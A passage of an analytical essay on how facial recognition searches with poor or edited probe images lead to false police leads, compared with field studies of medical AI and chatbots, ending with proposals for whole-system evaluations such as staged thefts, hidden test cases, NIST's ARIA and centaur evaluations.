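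The ruling also concerned what the detective had told the court that issued the warrant. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the court would not have issued it if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A duty to explain the identification could eventually extend to inputs. A judge who knows that the probe was a sketch, or that the candidate ranked ninth, can ask for more evidence before signing.

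This is an early decision by a trial court that has not yet established what happened, and other courts need not follow it. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's police department already had a policy of treating a match only as a lead. If that is right, his case lacked a consequence for ignoring the policy. Personal liability provides one, but only after the arrest and only for people who can find a lawyer.

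### Inspections and plans in Britain

Britain's Home Office commissioned an inspection after tests revealed racial bias in the software for the national database. The Home Office's *Summary* of those tests reported that the police were confident that their training and procedures protected against the bias. The inspectorate of constabulary, which examines police forces in England and Wales, published its findings in November 2026, and they undermine that confidence. According to the passages Bot Mutiny reproduces, some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

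The blurred and multi-face probes mentioned earlier come from the same inspection. Bot Mutiny attributes the finding to auditors and adds that such pictures made the system less able to return reliable matches. It gives no number, so the finding shows that British operators submit unsuitable pictures but not how often. When a picture contains several faces, the software may search for a bystander. If that bystander is in the gallery, the software will correctly identify them with a high score, even though they are not the person the operator was looking for.

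The inspectorate may have added to the problem. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported that it urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and not to close any investigation before checking its images against the national database. Searches rose from 252,798 in 2024 (POST's figure) to 291,341 in the year to March 2026, though other causes may explain the rise. A duty to search before closing a case is likely to lead to more searches with poor images, because an officer who would have judged a blurred frame useless now has to try it or explain why not. Such a rule needs an exception for images below a minimum quality.

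The data protection regulator, the ICO, audited retrospective facial recognition searches at Leicestershire Police and found both good practice and areas for improvement (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). By August it had audited five forces. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that forces complied less well with data protection law in retrospective searches than in live facial recognition. The regulator told them to keep clearer records of where personal information comes from and to obtain images for retrospective searches from "appropriate sources".

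That last recommendation is the closest the regulator comes to a rule on inputs, but it seems to concern whether police obtained a picture lawfully. A police artist's sketch has an appropriate source but is still a bad probe. Across the audits, the regulator found that forces met the expected standards in some areas but complied inconsistently, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

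New legislation could go further. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promised a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force, a legal code of practice, and independent tests of all such technologies for bias by age, sex and race. The announcement contains no rule on which images police may search with. It promises new software "without bias" on the basis of software tests, and the results described earlier came from sharp photographs of cooperative volunteers.

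The code of practice would be the natural place for a rule on sketches, edits and image quality. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. Until the government answers, each British force can still decide whether to search with a photofit.

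### Suspend searches, restrict the pictures, or rely on the "lead only" rule?

Garvie concluded in 2019 that American state and local police should stop using facial recognition until rules on inputs existed, and Liberty similarly called for a halt to its expansion in Britain. A suspension would prevent wrongful arrests based on facial recognition searches, but it would also prevent correct identifications, such as that of the man who assaulted a tourist in Glasgow. Police would fall back on methods that also lead to wrongful arrests, such as having witnesses browse mugshots.

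Gikay (2026), a response to the Home Office's consultation, adds that bans would prevent police from gaining the experience that good regulation requires. The argument is partly right, because no laboratory would have discovered that operators upload pictures with several faces. But the experience is useful only if somebody records it, and Police Scotland did not even track how many of its matches were correct. A test with volunteers revealed the bias in the British software, and a suspension would not have prevented that test. Gikay also cites more than 900 arrests in London, but those came from live facial recognition, where officers can check an alert on the spot.

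Not all campaigners ask for a complete halt. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of what they considered the "minimum, necessary" protections for a new law, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

Police forces mostly prefer the rule that a match is only a lead. It lets them use even a bad picture, which may help in a serious case, and in principle it covers every kind of error. When a detective checks an alibi and drops a false lead, the rule has worked, but this does not make the news. Still, the report about Robert Williams carried the warning, and New York and Florence had the rule too. British inspectors found investigators who did not know about it. The rule could also change. In 2018 an FBI official expected the bureau to accept face recognition as positive identification within two or three years. Police have not generally adopted that practice,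 but more accurate software will keep up the pressure to do so.

Police would lose little from a ban on searching with celebrity photographs and pasted features, because a match to those features is not evidence about the suspect. A ban on sketches is more debatable, but searches with them have low success rates, so the loss would be small, and a reviewer has no way to catch the artist's errors. Setting a minimum quality for camera footage is harder. A high minimum would lose real suspects whom recent software could find, but a low one would have allowed the stills that led police to Robert Williams and Trevis Williams.

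A police force has good reason to adopt both input rules and Detroit's rule on lineups, because they address different failures. Input rules would remove leads that no reviewer can properly check, while Detroit's rule would stop detectives from acting on leads they could have checked but did not. The known arrests give more support to Detroit's rule. Neither measure requires a suspension, but a force cannot enforce either unless it can show which picture each operator submitted, what the operator changed and what happened to the person on the list.

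## Does the same gap appear in medicine and with chatbots?

Like police, nurses and patients sometimes give software worse inputs than its testers did. A nurse may photograph an eye in a badly lit room, and a patient may describe a pain to a chatbot without saying where it is. Researchers have compared the results in both situations with tests on carefully chosen inputs. They could also check the software's answers against a diagnosis, whereas detectives rarely have a known answer to check against.

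### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment can preserve sight. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks.

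Google developed software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina and can return a result in under ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a test of the software on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The software detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders detected 74%. It wrongly flagged 4% of the other cases, compared with 2% for the humans. But the test used only "gradable" photographs, or those clear enough for a diagnosis.

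For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics over eight months, where they watched screenings and interviewed the nurses who took the pictures. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The software rejected more than a fifth of the pictures because they fell below the minimum quality it grades.

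Patients whose picture was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected picture, and sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

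None of this contradicts the 97%, because rejected pictures receive no diagnosis, so they can't add errors, and a test of gradable pictures excludes them. The researchers responded by changing the procedure. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how eye specialists began to review the rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records, so that a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

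### Eye screening on a larger scale

A larger Thai study measured the software's accuracy at nine clinics from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases among 7,651 patients, while the specialists who checked the same pictures detected 84.8%. The study referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, an ungradable picture or poor eyesight. Yuan and Lee's commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), noted that the problems with operators and cameras still had no validated solution.

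Clinics in India take up to three photographs of each eye and, if none is gradable, use drops to widen the pupil, which gives the operator more chances to get a good picture. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked 4,537 photographs that 45 sites had taken between 2019 and 2023. Several of the researchers work for Google. The software recognised 97.0% of severe cases as severe on the photographs it accepted, so its accuracy held up well in ordinary use.

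It still rejected 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while eye doctors judged only 13.1% ungradable. At least 351 of the 947 rejected photographs, or 37%, were therefore good enough for a specialist to grade. These are counts of photographs, not patients, so some of these patients may have got a usable picture on another attempt.

The high accuracy and the high rejection rate are connected. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict quality threshold so that the software would diagnose only from better pictures. A lower threshold would spare some patients a referral but would probably cause more errors. The 97% accuracy applies only to the photographs the software accepted, about four-fifths of the total, so a clinic also needs to know the rejection rate.

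Better photography can solve only part of the problem. In the Indian study, the software rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9% for younger people, possibly because older eyes are more often cloudy and their pupils open less. The operator also matters. The Hospitalist, a medical trade publication, reported on a study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains, although all the camera operators had received training.

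Rejection rates also vary between products and programmes. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, reports rates of 3% to 24%. It also describes a study in which the software rejected 36% of the images and the ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Even a modest rate affects many people at the planned scale. In *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, Google announced in 2024 that partners in India and Thailand aim to carry out six million screenings over ten years.

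### A chatbot trial with 1,298 people

With a medical chatbot, the patient is the operator and the input is a description in the patient's own words. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions including gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, with some details irrelevant to the diagnosis.

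Participants imagined being the patient. They chose a level of care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Four other doctors had listed the acceptable conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website.

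When the researchers gave the chatbots the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly searched the web, did about as well as these participants on the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

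### Where the right answers were lost

The transcripts show that many right answers disappeared in two stages.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | A relevant condition came up in the chat with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the chats, 26 percentage points below the models' own score. Another 34 points or more disappeared between the chat and the participant's final answer. A simple formula shows what this second loss means:

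share of right final answers = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Here *q* is the share of chats that contain a right answer, *a* is the share of those in which the user keeps it, and *r* is the share of the other chats after which the user finds the right answer anyway. With *q* at 69% and the final share of right answers below 34.5%, *a* can be at most about half, even if *r* is zero, so participants dropped the right answer in at least half of the chats that contained it.

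Missing information explains much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who asked about stomach pains but left out details about their severity, location and frequency that pointed to gallstones. The chatbot suggested indigestion.

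The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". That is true on average, but the second participant had described the symptoms about as well as the first.

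The second loss arose partly because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selections were only slightly more accurate than the models' full set of suggestions. Some participants relied on the chatbot's manner, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

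Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores also did not show which scenarios real people would find hard.

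The trial may overstate or understate the problem for real patients. Someone in real pain has more reason to describe it fully than a participant paid £2.25 to imagine it. But a real patient may also be frightened, and has no written symptoms to copy. The trial used models from 2024, which are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them will do better too.

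### Do chatbots that ask questions close the gap?

Doctors ask about symptoms because they do not expect patients to know which ones matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip this stage because they start from cases that somebody has already written up. It calls the difference between such a case and a patient's own first message the "preformulation gap".

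Google researchers tested one remedy, a chatbot that interviews the patient. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their real symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own.

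The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, which shows how much a chatbot can gain from a better conversation. The two that asked standard medical questions included the right diagnosis in their top five in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions did so in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, with no instructions on how to interview.

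These figures are much higher than the 34.5% in the Oxford-led trial, but Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, while Bean and colleagues scored what the user concluded. The closer comparison is with the 66–73% of Oxford chats in which a relevant condition came up. Even there, the scoring differed, because Breda and colleagues counted a list as correct if any of its five diagnoses matched the single diagnosis the participant reported receiving. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some had received it before the chat, which may have influenced what they mentioned.

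*SymptomAI* is therefore good evidence that asking users questions recovers information they would have left out. It does not show whether users then pick the right diagnosis from a list of five, which is the stage where the Oxford participants lost the most.

Another Google experiment came closer to testing what users gain. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 American adults, compared an ordinary chatbot with two that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, and participants who had them more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But people can feel prepared without understanding their condition, and the participant who trusted a confident-sounding chatbot may have felt prepared too.

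### When people make up for the software's mistakes

Users do not always make the results worse. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. It compared how well people answered alone, how well GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B answered alone, and how well people answered after chatting with one of the two models.

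In the usual benchmark format, the model replies with a single letter. Scores in this format differed from the results with users by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model write a normal answer, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the gap came from the unrealistic test format rather than the users.

On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama, the weaker model, did no worse than Llama alone. They lost some accuracy by asking ambiguous questions, but made up for it by spotting some of the model's mistakes. Across all subjects, GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points on the benchmark to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves.

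The formula from the Oxford trial shows how this can happen. Suppose users keep 90% of a model's right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, users end up at 84%, six points below the model alone. If it is right 65% of the time, they reach 69%, four points above the model alone, because there are more mistakes for them to correct.

This depends on users being able to recognise a mistake, as someone who knows some algebra can. Forensic examiners have a similar ability with faces, and in Phillips and colleagues' experiment, adding one examiner's ratings improved even the best algorithm's results. Doctors seem to benefit less consistently. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in its title. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only marginally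 better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

### Which of these problems resemble a police search?

The medical studies show three separate causes of error: the user leaves information out, supplies poor information, or misreads the output. Each has a counterpart in police work, but not all of the remedies apply there.

If a patient forgets to mention where the pain is, a chatbot can ask, because the patient still knows. Similarly, a detective who exported only one frame from a video can go back for more. But if the camera never recorded the suspect's jaw, no follow-up can recover it. The gains from interviewing patients are therefore a poor guide to what better procedures could achieve with a single bad still.

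The dark eye photograph is the closest match to poor security footage. In both cases, the operator submits a real picture of the right person, but it lacks detail that the software needs. The nurse, though, has the patient in the room and can take another photograph. The eye software also rejects pictures whose quality is too low, whereas a police system without a threshold returns a list of faces for almost any picture. Rejections caused problems for the Thai patients, but they prevent the software from presenting a guess as a result.

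People misread the output in both fields. A chatbot user given two or three possible conditions and a police reviewer given a list of candidates both have to choose without knowing whether the right answer is there. The typical harm differs, though, because many chatbot users dropped a correct suggestion, while reviewers in the known wrongful arrests accepted a wrong candidate.

Sketches, lookalikes and pasted features have no real counterpart in these studies. A patient may describe a symptom badly, but is not inventing data to get a result. The Thai nurses who edited rejected pictures came closest, since they too changed an input after the software failed to give an answer. But brightening a dark photograph of an eye adds no blood vessels, while a detective who pastes a stranger's mouth onto a suspect adds a feature the suspect may not have. The medical results therefore can't be used to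 estimate how many errors searches with such inputs cause.

Patients also have a strong reason to describe their symptoms honestly, because they suffer if the answer is wrong. When a detective runs a face search with an invented chin, a wrong match harms someone in the gallery with a similar chin, not the detective.

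## How could an evaluation test the whole search, from image to decision?

Researchers have tested recognition software, edited photographs and human reviewers separately, but those results do not show how often a police force's searches turn an innocent person into a suspect. A whole-system evaluation would measure this directly by testing the decisions that people and software reach together on the kinds of inputs they use at work. A testing body could run one mostly with existing methods. It would have to find out what inputs police use, then stage cases in which it knows the right answer.

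### Sampling real searches

The tester would draw a random sample of a police force's searches and sort the probe images into types, such as clear photographs, poor camera stills, edited pictures, sketches and pictures of lookalikes. The sample should come from the search system's automatic records, if it keeps them, because case files and officers' own logs can leave out searches. The tester would also need the original footage to identify edited pictures, because one with carefully pasted eyes can look like an ordinary photograph.

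A random sample can miss rare inputs. By a rule explained below, if 1,000 British searches included no sketches, sketches could still make up as much as 0.3% of all searches. At the current British rate of about 290,000 searches a year, that would be about 870 sketch searches a year. The tester could look for sketch searches separately, for example by asking which officers have composite software.

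### Staging crimes with volunteers

Logs record what police submitted but rarely who was in the picture, so the tester needs footage of people whose identity is certain. In its test of live facial recognition, the National Physical Laboratory gave each of its 401 volunteers a badge with a barcode and had it scanned each time they walked past the cameras, for a total of 3,988 walks. For a test of police searches, volunteers could take goods from a participating shop, and the shop's own cameras would film them.

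Recognition was easier in the laboratory's test than it would be in an investigation, because the laboratory told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they walked towards the camera and photographed them for the gallery on the same day. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) describes a more realistic source of gallery pictures. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had photographed the same volunteers repeatedly between 2012 and 2018, so the researchers could compare new pictures with old ones.

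The tester would put the volunteer's photograph in the gallery for some cases and leave it out for others, to get both mated and non-mated searches. The tester would also have to check that the volunteer doesn't already have a police photograph, because otherwise a search meant to be non-mated could return the right person.

For the sketches, other volunteers would witness the staged theft and describe the culprit to a police artist at least a day later. The drawings would then contain errors of memory and description, which NIST's 2014 sketch test left out.

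Working operators would receive the whole video and choose the frame themselves. In one part of the test they would work as they normally do. In another, the tester would assign the method at random, so that for the same theft some operators search with the original still and others with an edited version, a sketch or a lookalike's photograph. Operators tend to try sketches and edits after an ordinary search has failed, so without random assignment the tester could end up comparing sketches from difficult cases with photographs from easy ones, which would make the sketches look worse than they are.

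Reviewers and supervisors would then handle the results under their usual rules, and a detective would read the case file and decide whether to look for other evidence, arrange a lineup or request an arrest warrant. The case would end with that decision. The tester could prepare an alibi for the candidate that the detective would learn about only by asking. Since a realistic gallery contains real people, the tester would have to conceal their names and keep false leads out of actual investigations.

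The tester would keep the original video, every version of the picture, the settings, all the candidate lists and each decision. With these records, the tester could find the cause of an error by repeating the search with one step changed at a time. For example, if the wrong person was at the top of the list and disappears from it when the tester repeats the search without a chin that was pasted into the picture, then the pasted chin caused the false match.

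### Calculating the chance of a false lead

The main outcome is the chance that a search ends with reviewers passing an innocent person to investigators as a lead. All attempts to identify one face should count as one search. Otherwise, an operator who tried ten edits and got one wrong match would seem to have an error rate of only 10%.

The chance, *E*, is a sum over the types of input:

E = Σ *w* × *s* × *r* × *v*

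For each type of input:

- *w* is its share of all searches.
- *s* is the chance that the software returns at least one innocent person.
- *r* is the chance that the reviewer then picks an innocent person.
- *v* is the chance that a second reviewer or a supervisor approves that choice.

Without a threshold, *s* is practically 100% for every type of input. The tester can extend the formula to the detective's decision by multiplying it by the chance that the detective acts without finding other evidence.

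The tester has to measure *r* on candidates the software actually returned, and *v* on choices a reviewer actually made. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed why in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*. They used four commercial algorithms to find pairs of different people with high similarity scores, and 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs of faces each. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that passed only lenient thresholds and 21% of those that passed strict ones, which leave only the closest lookalikes.

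A tester who measured reviewers on the easier pairs and applied the result to a system with a strict threshold would therefore underestimate *r* by more than half. The strict threshold is still safer overall. Moving from one false match per 1,000 comparisons to one per 100,000 cuts the software's false matches by a factor of 100, while the share that reviewers miss rises about 2.5 times. The number of false matches missed by both the software and the reviewers therefore falls by a factor of roughly 40.

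A system that never returns anybody would look perfect on *E* alone, so the tester should also report how often the search puts forward the right person when that person is in the gallery, and how often operators reject a picture as unsuitable.

### When better software comes with more false leads

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a police force runs 10,000 searches a year, all for people who are not in its gallery. After the first year, it buys new software that halves the false positive rate for every type of input. On clear photographs, the kind used in most benchmarks, the rate falls from 2% to 1%. Officers hear that the software is better and begin to submit pictures they would previously have considered too poor to search with.

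| Invented example | Clear photographs | Poor stills | Sketches and edited pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, year 1 | 8,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Searches, year 2 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Software returns somebody (*s*), year 1 | 2% | 20% | 50% | |
| Software returns somebody (*s*), year 2 | 1% | 10% | 25% | |
| Reviewer picks somebody (*r*), both years | 10% | 25% | 40% | |
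| Second check approves (*v*), both years | 50% | 60% | 80% | |
| Innocent people put forward, year 1 | 8 | 54 | 32 | 94 |
| Innocent people put forward, year 2 | 3 | 45 | 80 | 128 |

The number of innocent people put forward rises by 36%, although the software is twice as good on every type of input. With the first year's mix of pictures, the new software would have produced 47 false leads. The change in the mix multiplied that number by 2.7.

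A benchmark that used only clear photographs would record an improvement from 2% to 1% and miss the increase. The table also shows that a new rule would help most if it covered sketches and edited pictures, which make up a tenth of the second year's searches but cause 80 of the 128 false leads. If the force stopped running those searches and did not replace them, 48 false leads would remain.

### How many staged searches are enough?

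Suppose a tester runs *n* independent searches and none of them produces a false lead. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 searches without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. It takes 3,000 searches without an error to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the level that British police guidance suggests for false alerts in live facial recognition.

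The rule requires independent trials, and repeated tests of the same people are not independent. At the strictest threshold it reported, the National Physical Laboratory recorded no false alerts in 3,988 walks. If the walks were independent, the upper limit on the false alert rate would be 3/3,988, or about 0.075%. But at a lower threshold, the 48 false alerts came from 27 of the 401 volunteers, because someone who resembles a person in the gallery on one walk will probably resemble them on the next. If each volunteer counts as one trial, the limit is 3/401, or about 0.75%.

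The laboratory expected fewer than 1 false alert in 20,000 at this threshold with a watchlist a tenth of the size. Adjusted for size in the same way, the two limits become about 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 1,300. The laboratory's estimate may well be right, but zero false alerts from 401 people can't establish it with 95% confidence.

The number of different faces matters as much as the number of people who judge them. Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers' error rates at the strictest setting varied nearly twofold between algorithms, and they suggest that some algorithms suit human review better than others. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, but each algorithm had only three pairs at that setting, so one unusually close pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

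The tester needs enough errors to estimate their rate. In the invented example, a random sample of 3,000 searches from the second year would contain about 38 false leads, and the estimate of 1.28% would have a margin of error of about 0.40 percentage points. That margin is too wide to distinguish the second year's rate from the first year's 0.94%. The tester could instead stage 1,000 searches of each type and weight the results by each type's share in the logs. If those shares are accurate, the margin falls to about 0.29 points, because more of the tests involve the inputs that cause most of the errors.

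### Scenario tests by Homeland Security

The closest existing model for the staged part is a series of DHS-funded tests at a facility in Maryland, where volunteers use complete systems, with camera and software, in a mock-up of a border crossing or an airport. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) reports that DHS had selected more than 200 commercial systems for testing since 2018. The testers measure how long each person takes, whether the system captures and matches a picture, how satisfied users are, and whether results differ between demographic groups.

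Tests that include image capture reveal failures that tests on stored pictures miss, because the software in a stored-picture test never receives the missing pictures. In a 2018 test, 333 volunteers used 11 face cameras, and every camera failed to capture some of them. The test produced 3,324 pictures, about 9% fewer than one per person per camera.

Good parts also did not guarantee a good system. A later test aimed for systems to identify 99% of volunteers correctly. Every system had passed an expert review, but Yevgeniy Sirotin, one of the scientists, told a webinar that combining a camera and an algorithm without further testing might have about a 12% chance of success, Defense Daily reported.

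A system that a government agency has chosen and configured can do much better. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes tests of American airport identity checks with more than 1,600 volunteers. Face capture and matching each worked more than 99% of the time, and a check took 23 seconds on average. The matching rate was lowest for Black volunteers, at 98%.

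But airport travellers want the system to recognise them, and the camera takes the picture by a fixed procedure. Nobody selects a frame from a video, edits it or chooses from a list of 200 candidates. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), which runs the Maryland tests, told the state's legislature that the performance of biometric systems on altered images "is generally not well understood". It recommended that any performance figure come with a description of the use it applies to. Edakoth and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory, point out that the testing standards do not cover the reviewer either.

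### Error-rate studies of forensic examiners

Forensic scientists have measured human decisions for longer. In a "black-box" study, researchers give examiners pairs of fingerprints or cartridge cases, knowing which pairs share a source, and record the examiners' conclusions without studying how they reached them. Cuellar and colleagues cite one such study in which fingerprint examiners wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs from different sources and missed 7.5% of true matches. In a firearms study, the corresponding rates were 1.01% and 0.37%.

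Unlike software benchmarks, these studies test the person whose judgement reaches the court. But Cuellar and colleagues warn that critics have questioned the methods behind the figures. They cite a 2024 review, also led by Cuellar, that found methodological problems in every black-box study of firearms comparison.

The measured error rate depends on how researchers count the answer "inconclusive". Suppose examiners judge 1,000 pairs from different sources, call 10 of them matches, exclude 690 and find 300 inconclusive. The false positive rate is 1.0% if the inconclusive answers count as correct and 1.4% if researchers leave them out. If examiners should have been able to exclude those 300 pairs, 31% of all the answers are wrong. A study of face searches would need to settle this in advance, because reviewers can also decline to decide. The outcome proposed here partly avoids the problem because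 it depends on whether an innocent person was put forward. But reviewers could still improve their score by declining difficult cases during the test when they would normally put someone forward.

These studies will also underestimate the error rate if the best examiners are the most likely to volunteer, or if participants skip the hardest pairs. Participants receive pairs that somebody has already prepared, so the studies don't test the choice of evidence, just as face benchmarks don't test the choice of picture.

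### Hidden test cases

Examiners in these studies also know they are taking a test. A laboratory can avoid this by mixing mock cases into ordinary work, as the Houston Forensic Science Center has done since 2015. The analysts know that mock cases exist but not which ones they are. This measures how carefully and quickly they normally work, including at the end of a long shift.

Hidden test cases are difficult to prepare when they require realistic physical evidence and paperwork. A face search needs only a video file and a plausible request from a detective, so a police force could submit footage of staged thefts through its usual channel at low cost. This would test both the operator's choice of picture and the reviewer's judgement, whereas the simpler method of adding known faces to candidate lists tests only the reviewer's judgement.

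The weakness of hidden cases is their small number. Twenty a month would give 240 in a year, and even if none led to an error, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 1.25%. Hidden cases are therefore better for checking whether an open test was realistic than for estimating the rate of a rare error on their own.

Ordinary casework can supply many more searches, but their correct answers aren't known. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) describes how the FBI tracked its fingerprint system for five years after installing it. Examiners had confirmed every candidate above a certain score, so the FBI let the system declare those matches automatically, which ended human review of about 25% of the hits.

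The FBI's method used real inputs and real decisions, but it treated the examiner's agreement as proof that the system was right. If examiners sometimes agree because the system's score is high, the method overstates the system's accuracy. The risk is greater with faces, because experiments have shown that software's results influence people who compare faces. A police force could use operational records to learn which pictures its operators submit, but it would still need staged cases to measure errors.

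### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) introduced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, a programme that tries to bring ordinary users into the testing of AI products. It has three levels of testing. Model testing checks a product's claimed abilities, and the pilot uses a fixed set of prompts for this. In red teaming, people try to make the product break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose.

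According to NIST, five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, to plan a meal and to plan a trip. Field testers chose their own series, diet or destination and wrote their own questions, so they controlled the input as a police operator does.

NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications. A higher score means more risk, up to a maximum of 10.

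| Application and task | Fixed prompts | People trying to break the rules | Everyday users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television plots | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each did a different task. Comparisons within a row are also rough, because the three levels use partly different questions. Still, fixed prompts gave the lowest risk score for two applications and the highest for the third, the meal planner, possibly because its few prompts included odd requests, such as hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". A tester therefore can't adjust a benchmark score by a fixed amount to predict how a product will do with everyday users.

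Testers in the pilot rated how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but NIST did not observe whether they did. The pilot's scores also combine users' opinions with labels from trained annotators, so a score of 4.29 does not measure the share of users who received harmful advice. An evaluation of police searches needs to record whether the reviewer put the candidate forward, because the reviewer's own rating of how likely they would be to do so is a poor substitute.

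### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed that AI researchers make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains that such a test has to specify who the person is, what the person and the system can see and do, and how to score the result. It expresses the team's performance, *Y*, as a function of computing, *K*, and minutes of human time, *L*:

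Y = f(K, L)

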